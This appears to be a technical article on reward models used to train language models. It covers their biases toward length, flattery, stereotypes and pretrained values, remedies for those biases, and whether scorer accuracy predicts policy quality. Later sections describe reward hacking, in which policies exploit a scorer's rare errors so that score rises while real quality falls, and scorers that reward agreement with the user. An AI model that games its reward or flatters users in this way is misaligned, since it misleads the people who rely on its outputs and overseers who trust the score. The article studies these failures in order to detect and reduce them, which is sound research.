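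The study tested 26 models on general-knowledge pairs from RM-Bench, with five changes to the prompts and five to the answers. In the published results, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Four models showed no significant fall under any of the ten changes. Synonyms and translations can distort a text, so part of the lost confidence may be justified.

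Falls were much smaller in mathematics and code, which Zang and colleagues interpret as robustness. The falls may also be small because many scorers are barely better than guessing on RM-Bench's mathematics and code, and confidence that starts near 50% has little room to fall.

### Sound answers against hacked ones

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs in which the worse answer has one added fault but the same length and structure as the sound one. The faults are of 13 kinds. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys wrote or revised sound answers on law, policy and compliance. A language model then added one fault to each, such as an unsupported authority or a missing step in the argument, and law students reviewed the pairs. The faulty answers average 1.01 times the length of the sound ones, so a preference for longer answers can't explain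 the results. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench's Chat Hard section.

Eight scalar scorers preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Results for single faults varied far more:

| Scorer | All faults | Caveats removed |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 62.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 79.9% | 77.1% |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% |
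| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% |

When one answer in a pair had its caveats removed, the GRM scorer gave the original a higher score only 21.4% of the time, yet it scored every pair correctly for one of the reasoning faults. The 21.4% appears to come from about 70 pairs, so it is uncertain by about ten points either way, but it is still far below the 50% expected by chance. People who rate everyday conversations may prefer a direct answer to a hedged one. In legal advice the caveat is often part of the correct answer, so a scorer trained on everyday conversations can fail there even if its training labels were right.

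### Agreement with the user

Testing for flattery requires separate prompts in which the user expresses an opinion that the answer can agree with. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 such questions, such as whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques". The language-model judges preferred the flattering answer in about 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. The scalar scorers preferred flattery about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so a scorer can match the overall human rate and still make many mistakes on individual pairs.

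A developer can also keep the two answers fixed and reverse the user's opinion in the prompt. Suppose one answer defends modern art and the other criticises it. If the answer that agrees with the user scores higher under both prompts, the scorer is rewarding agreement. The test uses the margin between the two answers' scores under each prompt, because scores from different prompts aren't directly comparable.

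### Social stereotypes

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested social bias with 2,123 pairs of sentences that could continue a short text. One sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. Converting their results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 into percentages gives:

| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Preferred the sentence against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
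| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The total looks neutral only because opposite biases cancel. The religion result could be chance, as there are so few pairs.

Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. In a second dataset, the sentences differ only in whether a pronoun is male, female or neutral. ArmoRM, another public scorer, showed almost no overall preference between male and female pronouns there, but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five scorers studied in depth. Both results can be true because a scorer that favoured "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses could show no overall preference.

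Avoiding stereotypes isn't always a sign of good judgement. When a stereotype was paired with an irrelevant sentence, four of the five scorers scored the relevant sentence higher in 87–95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56%. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text reduced this to about 13%, so much of the problem came from the prompt.

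Results on standard test sets predict only some of these biases. Across 24 models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with more avoidance of stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The family of the underlying language model predicted the race and religion results better than the RewardBench score did.

### Values from the starting model

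A scorer can have preferences that did not come from its training pairs. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for them by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranking the results. Earlier work with this method had found that a scorer built on Google's Gemma ranked forms of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama ranked forms of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

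Llama scorers ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma scorers did, and Gemma scorers ranked words about relationships higher. This pattern held across ten leading scorers and 54 wordings of the prompt. It reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

To trace the source, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. If one model gives a word probability p and another gives it q, they compute

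$$
\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)
$$

The first part gives weight to words that at least one model would plausibly write. A rise in probability from 10% to 50% counts for 0.48, but a rise from one in a million to five in a million counts for almost nothing. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes.

More preference data weakens the inherited difference. Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma scorers with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, many times the size of HelpSteer2-Preference. Even with that much data, scorers built on Qwen differed from the other two families.

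There is no correct choice between love and freedom, so this bias is not an error in the way that preferring a false summary is. But nobody asked the raters about it, and it would not show up in any accuracy figure. With this method, researchers don't need to guess the top-ranked words in advance. Its weakness is that one-word answers are very unlike normal use, although earlier experiments with somewhat longer answers gave similar results.

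### How far the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to balance the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer has the exaggerated feature, then trained the scorers further. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the scorers' and people's preference rates for the features fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The scorers kept their performance on RewardBench. Most of the disagreement remained, though, so balancing did more to correct how often the scorers favoured a feature than in which pairs they favoured it.

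Wu and colleagues instead trained a scorer to give paraphrases similar scores. Their loss adds a penalty for the squared difference between the score of an answer and that of its paraphrase:

$$
\bigl(r(x,y)-s\bigr)^2+\alpha\,\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\bigr)^2
$$

Here s is a human rating, ỹ is the paraphrase, and α sets the weight of the penalty, usually 10. The benefit extended to changes other than paraphrasing:

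| RewardBench section | Ordinary scorer, original pairs | Ordinary scorer, altered pairs | With penalty, original pairs | With penalty, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues report that accuracy on Chat Hard falls by 16.6 points from the original to the altered pairs without the penalty, and by 8.7 points with it. More than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs. This would not matter if the lost accuracy had depended on shortcuts, but on Safety the scorer trained with the penalty is less accurate on both the original and the altered pairs.

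Length corrections adjust the score itself. If padding an answer to twice its length raises its score by 0.5 on average, subtracting 0.72 times the natural logarithm of the length cancels the increase, since the logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. But the correction also takes 0.5 from the score of an answer that is twice as long because it covers twice as much. In 2020, OpenAI researchers made a similar adjustment to human judgements of their models' summaries. Their larger policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about five points, to about 65%, so length explained only part of people's preference.

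Another approach is to train separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested Nemotron-340B-Reward, which outputs both. Its correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In mathematics and code the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily, and removing length from the score doesn't help a model that can't detect the error.

HARVE is a method for editing w, the weights of the scoring layer, without further training. The developers take pairs in which the scorer preferred the hacked answer, and average the difference between the hidden states of the hacked and sound answers. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction v. They then change the weights to

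$$
w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha\,(w\cdot v)\,v
$$

When there are several kinds of fault, the edit removes the part of w that lies in the space spanned by all their directions. At α = 1, moving along v no longer changes the score, so the average fooled pair becomes a tie. Above 1, moving along v lowers the score instead of raising it. The values of α chosen for the eight scorers ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edit reversed the preference.

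The edits raised accuracy on the targeted faults by 15 to 36 points, more than fine-tuning on the same examples did for any scorer. Accuracy on the other faults changed by −1.9 to +4.4 points. Seven of the eight scorers improved on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, and RM-Mistral improved most, from 44.4% to 65.1%. These RM-Bench gains are weaker evidence than they look, because Liu, Bo and colleagues chose each edit's strength partly by its effect on RM-Bench. They did not use the edited scorers to train a policy.

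All these remedies and tests depend on someone having thought of the feature. The developers of Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a public scorer, trained it on data designed to counter known biases. In the Reward Auditor tests, its confidence did not fall when both answers became longer or gained formatting. But adding an irrelevant username or web link to the prompt hurt it more than it hurt any of the other 25 models, and so did translating the answers. Its resistance to length was also narrow. On RM-Bench, where only one of the two answers may be longer, its accuracy fell from 84.6% on Easy pairs to 50.2% on Hard ones.

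## Does higher accuracy give a better trained model?

Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to run RewardBench 2 on a typical scorer with 8 billion parameters, but two days on 16 GPUs to train one policy. Most developers therefore choose a scorer by its accuracy and hope it will also produce the best policy. This is reasonable for best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, developers can use accuracy to rule out bad scorers, but it doesn't reliably predict which of several decent ones will work best.

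### If the errors were random

In the simplest theory, the score s of a response is its true quality q plus noise z. Quality and noise are independent, and both follow normal distributions. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, then

$$
\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}
$$

To see why, take two responses to one prompt. Their difference in quality and their difference in score are also normal, with the same correlation ρ. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the quality difference is U and the score difference is

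$$
\rho\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,V
$$

where V is independent of U. The scorer gets the pair wrong when the two differences have opposite signs. If U and V are the coordinates of a point on a plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the signs differ in two opposite wedges with an angle of arccos ρ each. The share of wrong pairs is therefore 2 arccos ρ divided by the full circle, 2π. One minus that share is the formula above.

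The same model gives the part of a score gain that is real. With averages set to zero, the expected quality of a response with score c is

$$
\mathbb{E}[q\mid s=c]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2}\,c=\rho^2c
$$

Here σ_q and σ_z are the standard deviations of quality and noise. If picking high-scoring responses raises the average score by 1 point, quality rises by only ρ² points, and the rest of the increase is noise.

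| Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Real share of the score's gain | Quality gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

The last column shrinks in proportion to ρ, not ρ². A scorer with 75% accuracy overstates the improvement by a factor of two but still achieves 71% of the improvement a perfect scorer would. Raising accuracy from 65% to 75% improves quality slightly more than raising it from 75% to 90%.

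Accuracy here means agreement with true quality, so developers first have to correct the measured accuracy for wrong labels. The scorer measured at 72% earlier had a corrected accuracy of about 82%, so the real share of the gain is 0.71. Using the uncorrected figure would give 0.41.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the same model but solved it numerically. Some real scorers deviated far from the resulting curve in best-of-N. In the model, quality keeps rising as N grows, because independent normal noise can never make a higher-scoring response worse on average. Quality hardly fell in one of their experiments, but in another it fell noticeably with nearly every scorer. Those scorers must have made errors of another kind, such as systematically overrating some bad responses.

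### Ten scorers with flipped labels

To measure how well accuracy predicts results, Wen and colleagues trained ten scorers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every scorer took a turn as the reference reward, which stands in for human judgement, while the other nine served as imperfect scorers. That gave 90 combinations. For each one they computed

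$$
\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}
$$

where J is the average reference reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimised with the imperfect scorer, and π* the policy optimised directly with the reference. If direct optimisation raises the average from 1 to 3 and the imperfect scorer raises it to 2.2, the result is 0.6.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N with N = 1,280, and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, although 0.75 is fairly strong by ordinary standards. Scorers with similar accuracy still led to quite different results.

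These correlations are also rough, since the 90 combinations involve only ten scorers. In a second experiment with the same scorers and again no KL penalty, the correlation for PPO was 0.48 instead of 0.61. It rose to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, possibly because the penalty kept the policy closer to where it started. With a penalty of 0.10, it was 0.63.

Flipping labels produces scorers of very different quality, which makes their results easier to predict. Wen and colleagues also compared scorers trained on different amounts of data and scorers built on models of different sizes. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well among the scorers trained on different amounts of data, perhaps because they were so similar. Developers also usually choose between similar candidates, so they should probably expect a figure below 0.75.

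How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the test pairs. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, against 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in other categories. With PPO, the correlation for the same mathematics pairs was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to others. Pairs of very good and middling responses were better for predicting PPO results, while pairs of middling and poor responses were better for best-of-N. PPO pushes the policy further, so the scorer more often compares good responses.

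Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two, which gives ten pairs instead of one, raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between random samples of test responses, which had a standard deviation of about 0.04 with two responses per prompt. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. But the extra responses require more human comparisons, and for a fixed number of comparisons, the benefit faded quickly in best-of-N and was not significant in PPO. Calibration error was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

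### How a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Accuracy ignores the distances between scores, but reinforcement learning depends on them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this effect through reward variance, which is the variance of the scores of a policy's own responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses:

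$$
\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\bigr]
$$

In this invented example, two scorers rate three responses on a scale from −1 to 1, but scorer P uses most of that range for nonsense that the policy never writes.

| | Starting probability | True quality | Scorer P | Scorer Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 20% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
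| Response B | 40% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Response C | 40% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | | 0.00006 | 0.15 |
| Average quality after one step | | | 0.401 | 0.425 |

The policy's average quality starts at 0.400. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each response, and the exponentials of these numbers set the probabilities. The gradient for response i is then

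$$
p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)
$$

where pᵢ is its probability, rᵢ its score and r̄ the average score. With P, every score is so close to the average that the gradient almost vanishes. With Q, the first step improves quality about 30 times as much, even though Q ranks B and C the wrong way round.

Q's mistake does little harm because both B and C lose probability to A. If Q had swapped A and B instead, it would still rank two of three pairs correctly, but training would push the policy towards a mediocre response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusts the accuracy measure by weighting wrong rankings according to how much they harm training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted measures usually tracked the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did. The correlation could still be weak, so they are not yet a reliable test.

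Razin and colleagues prove a general limit on learning speed. Let t_γ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by γ. Then

$$
t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\,\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Bigr)^{1/3}}
$$

S is the set of training prompts and π₀ is the starting policy. C depends on γ, the KL penalty, the maximum response length, and how much the network's outputs change when its weights change. The limit applies to gains in true quality as well as in the score. Cutting the reward variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the scorer is. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also gives only a minimum time, so learning can still be slow when the variance is high.

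A second theorem covers policies with a separate adjustable number for each response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate scorer that improves the policy arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it fast. The inaccurate scorer rates a single excellent response far above all the others and ranks the rest backwards, so with 100 possible responses it gets at most 2% of pairs right. Nobody would train such a scorer, but its existence rules out any general guarantee based on accuracy alone.

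### The experiment with a perfectly accurate scorer

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several scorers, using the public scorer ArmoRM as the reference reward. They trained five of the scorers on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, whose responses the policy itself had written, and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. A sixth scorer kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring variance.

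| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on-policy | Accuracy off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, squeezed distances | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scorer improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate scorers. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the trained scorers even did better than ArmoRM, although success was measured by ArmoRM's own scores. After one pass, the gain in reference reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain, with a correlation of 0.94.

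The negative correlation with accuracy comes from only six scorers, one of them perfectly accurate by construction and low in variance, and Razin and colleagues say that other sets of scorers can show a different relationship. The five trained scorers also rank in exactly the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so we can't tell from them which of the two helped. The squeezed scorer is stronger evidence because it differs from ArmoRM only in the distances between its scores.

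The advantage of a less accurate scorer is also temporary. In longer training, the reference reward levelled off sooner with a less accurate scorer and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit the scorer's errors. Policies trained with accurate scorers usually reached a given reference reward at a smaller KL distance from the starting policy. The experiment ran for only six passes, which favours scorers that raise the reference reward quickly, though such short runs are common in practice.

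Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but doesn't solve the problem. Training estimates the gradient from a sample of responses, and when the true gradient is tiny, random error dominates the estimate. A larger scale amplifies both the gradient and the error. In preliminary tests, rescaling didn't change the results. Sampling more responses per prompt would reduce the random error but require more computing. Razin and colleagues also suggest training scorers to leave larger margins, but they did not test this.

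Reward variance depends on the policy, so a scorer can work well for one policy but not another. In a further experiment with four public scorers, the scorer that gave the highest reference reward differed between starting policies. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on RewardBench, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but the reference reward did not rise to match, because high variance without accuracy mainly makes the policy learn the wrong behavior faster.

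### Errors too rare to show up in the accuracy

A scorer with very high accuracy can still lead to a bad policy if optimisation finds its few remaining errors. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently small error guarantees a good policy, but how small it must be depends on the data distribution. For any fixed error above zero, there are realistic distributions where a scorer with that error can lead to a very bad policy. Penalties for moving away from the starting policy don't remove the problem.

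Suppose a policy writes a certain bad response once in 1,000 attempts, and the scorer rates it 1 point above all the others. The scorer ranks every other pair correctly, so its accuracy on random pairs of the policy's responses is 99.8%. If we sample 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-16), we get the bad response 1.6% of the time, because it rarely appears among the 16. If we sample 1,000, we get it 63% of the time.

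Reinforcement learning can do worse. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1 and the other scores close together, the best policy multiplies the odds of the bad response by about 22,000 and writes it 96% of the time. At β = 1 it would write it only 0.3% of the time, but a penalty that strong also limits what the policy can learn from the correct scores. Training takes time to reach the best policy, and the bad response is so rare at first that it provides little to learn from. Still, if the fault occurs on all prompts, a run that samples 2,048 responses per step would include about two bad responses in every step.

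Best-of-N is safer because it can make any response at most N times as likely as before. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, turn this observation into a guarantee. They compare best-of-N with some better target policy and measure how often each beats the starting policy. If the scorer misranks a share ε of pairs written by the starting policy, then, up to a constant factor, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most

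$$
N\,\varepsilon\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\;+\;\text{a search term}
$$

The search term accounts for good responses that the starting policy writes too rarely to find among N samples. It shrinks as N grows, while the first term increases, so an intermediate N is best. With N chosen well, no other method of choosing among sampled responses has a substantially better worst case.

This guarantee is too weak to use directly for ordinary scorers. With an error of 0.1% and N = 16, the first term is about 0.11. With an error of 25%, it passes 1 at N = 3, which is more than a win rate can fall. The bound covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, whereas in the normal-noise model a 75% accurate scorer still does well at N = 16. Real scorers probably lie between these two cases.

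Sriraman and Block also propose a safeguard against choosing N too large. The system picks at random from the top 1/M of the samples, with M fixed in advance, instead of always returning the top response. Drawing more samples then no longer increases exposure to rare errors, although developers still have to choose M.

### Tests with trained policies

Wen's and Razin's experiments used one reward model to evaluate policies trained with another. Malik and colleagues instead measured performance on standard tests, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks. For best-of-N, they generated 16 responses to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT and used each of 113 scorers to select one. The correlation between a scorer's RewardBench 2 average and the performance of its selected responses was 0.87.

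Such a high correlation depends partly on the policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but more of those policies' 16 responses were correct, so the scorer's choice mattered less. They used the weaker policy because it made the differences between scorers clearer. A developer with a strong policy will probably benefit less from a more accurate scorer, at least on tasks the policy already does well.

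For reinforcement learning, they trained the same policy with 17 scorers, using PPO. Its average over nine tests was 54.1 before training. These are five of the 17 results:

| Scorer's starting model and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, both data sources | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, both data sources | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
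| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data, high learning rate, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. The scorer with the highest RewardBench 2 score also had the highest best-of-16 score, but using it for PPO improved the policy by 0.4 points. A scorer 23 points lower on RewardBench 2 improved the policy by 6.1 points.

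Across all 17 scorers in the published results, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and performance after PPO is about 0.72. This comes mostly from three scorers trained on reversed labels, and without them the correlation is −0.72. The negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, because the most accurate scorers were also the ones that matched the policy least well. Nine scorers came from the same line of models as the policy and had trained on preference data with similar prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policy scored between 59.5 and 60.7 after training with each of them, with no clear relationship between the two figures.

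The mismatch hurt the policy's performance. All three scorers built on Llama Instruct left the policy between 54.5 and 56.4, even though Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 share a Llama base model. A lower KL penalty did not close the gap. Scorers trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, also did worse, though by less. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top scorer's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the scorer. Amazon's Rufus-Air team did, however, improve its policy with a downloaded scorer.

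Malik and colleagues report results for the best version of each policy saved during training. A careful developer would choose the same version, but reporting only that one hides any later decline. The test therefore can't show whether more accurate scorers would have allowed longer training before quality fell.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to compare models trained with nine popular scorers. They had each scorer rate 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top response became the chosen one and a randomly picked lower-ranked response became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each scorer's pairs and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. They collected 12,190 votes in six days.

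Four of the nine scorers left the model no better than before training. These included Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average on RM-Bench, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine. Training with Athene-RM-70B produced the best model, which scored 38 points above the starting model on the site's Elo-like scale, enough to win about 55% of votes against the starting model.

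Frick and colleagues then checked which offline measures would have predicted this order. The best predictor was plain accuracy on 16,038 pairs that users of the same site had judged. Scores on Frick and colleagues' test collection, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), had an overall correlation of 0.77 with the final ratings. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings, though all nine scorers did well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little. A scorer's results in its weakest categories predicted the final ratings better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

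With nine scorers, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The test pairs and the final votes also came from the same site, so scorers that fitted its users' tastes had an advantage in both. Developers therefore have reason to test a scorer on judgements from the people the policy will serve. DPO may also have made accuracy look more useful, because it used only the order of the scores, so reward variance could not matter as it does in reinforcement learning.

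*R-Align* (2026) is consistent with the PPO results, although it used generative judges instead of scalar scorers. It trained a Qwen3-8B policy under two judges with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE. The reward rose steadily under both, but the policy's performance on separate tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

### Whose responses to test on

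During reinforcement learning, the scorer rates only the policy's own responses, so its accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the scorer trained entirely on off-policy pairs (other models' responses) was the most accurate of five scorers on UltraFeedback, at 76.2%, but the least accurate on the policy's responses, at 58.7%. Scorers of this kind worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Training on a mixture avoided most of the trade-off. With 75% on-policy pairs, accuracy was 65.6% on the policy's responses and 73.2% on UltraFeedback.

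Wen and colleagues found less benefit from on-policy testing. When they measured accuracy on the policy's own responses instead of the original RewardBench pairs, the correlation with results rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. The two findings are compatible because the scorers differed in different ways. Wen's differed only in how many of their training labels were wrong, which should affect their judgement of any model's responses. Razin's had learned from different models' responses, and testing them on responses that don't come from the policy hides the effect of that difference. On-policy testing is therefore most useful for comparing scorers with different training data, as developers usually do when they consider a public scorer.

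### When accuracy is enough

For best-of-N, accuracy on the policy's own responses is close to the right measure. Razin and colleagues prove that a scorer that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for this method, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. The same reasoning applies when a scorer is used to pick the chosen and rejected responses for DPO. Developers still need to measure accuracy on prompts like those in actual use, and to keep N small enough that the scorer's rare errors seldom determine which response is selected.

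Reinforcement learning needs a scorer with at least some accuracy. The worst scorer trained on reversed labels cut the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Accuracy also matters more in longer training runs, because extra steps can make up for a scorer that the policy learns from slowly, but they also give the policy more time to exploit a scorer's errors. Choosing a less accurate scorer for its high variance makes sense only for a short run.

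Developers can measure reward variance with little extra work by sampling eight responses from the policy to each of a few hundred training prompts, scoring them, computing the variance for each prompt, and averaging the results. To compare two scorers, they should first divide each one's scores by their standard deviation on a common set of varied responses, because otherwise the scorer with the larger scale will seem better. The theorem gives no minimum variance to aim for, so the measurement is mainly useful for choosing between scorers of similar accuracy. If two scorers are close in both accuracy and variance, a short training run with each, judged by people or an independent scorer, is a better guide than a one-point difference in accuracy.

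## Checking the score while a model is trained on it

A scorer's held-out pairs contain responses collected before the model's training began. Training then makes the model produce more high-scoring responses, including those that the scorer overrates. Raising the score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes is called reward hacking.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible responses to one prompt:

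| Response | How often the policy writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The scorer overrates only C, so it ranks 92% of random pairs of different responses correctly. With best-of-N, average quality rises from 0.74 for a single response to 0.84 at N = 4. Quality then falls to 0.76 at N = 16 and 0.47 at N = 100, where C is among the samples 87% of the time. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline in quality.

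### Real quality against KL distance

Checking the score against human judgments would take thousands of votes at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT work as a reference. It labelled 100,000 pairs of policy responses, and they trained scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each scorer, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the average reference reward.

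In both cases it rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in reference reward:

$$
R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)
$$

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the scorer's errors cancel it. Both differ between scorers and between the two methods. For best-of-N, the KL distance is log N − (N − 1)/N. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

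Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$
d^*_{\text{best-of-}N}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}
$$

With invented coefficients of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, best-of-N peaks at d = 2:

| N | KL distance | d | Gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Halving β would double the gain at the peak and move the peak from N = 147 to N = 24 million. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.5, a KL distance of 20. By a KL distance of 148, the policy is no better than when it started. Reinforcement learning generally uses far more KL distance than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

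Larger scorers had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly depended on scorer size, so a larger scorer mainly delayed the decline. Scorers of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved with more. Training on four times as many different pairs helped, but making four passes over the same pairs did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance.

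In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty made training settle earlier but didn't give a higher reference reward at any given KL distance, so stopping early would have done as well. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Because independent normal noise can't explain a fall in quality, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the scorer had trained on. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are the responses that best-of-N selected with a small scorer:

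| N | Selected response | Score | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
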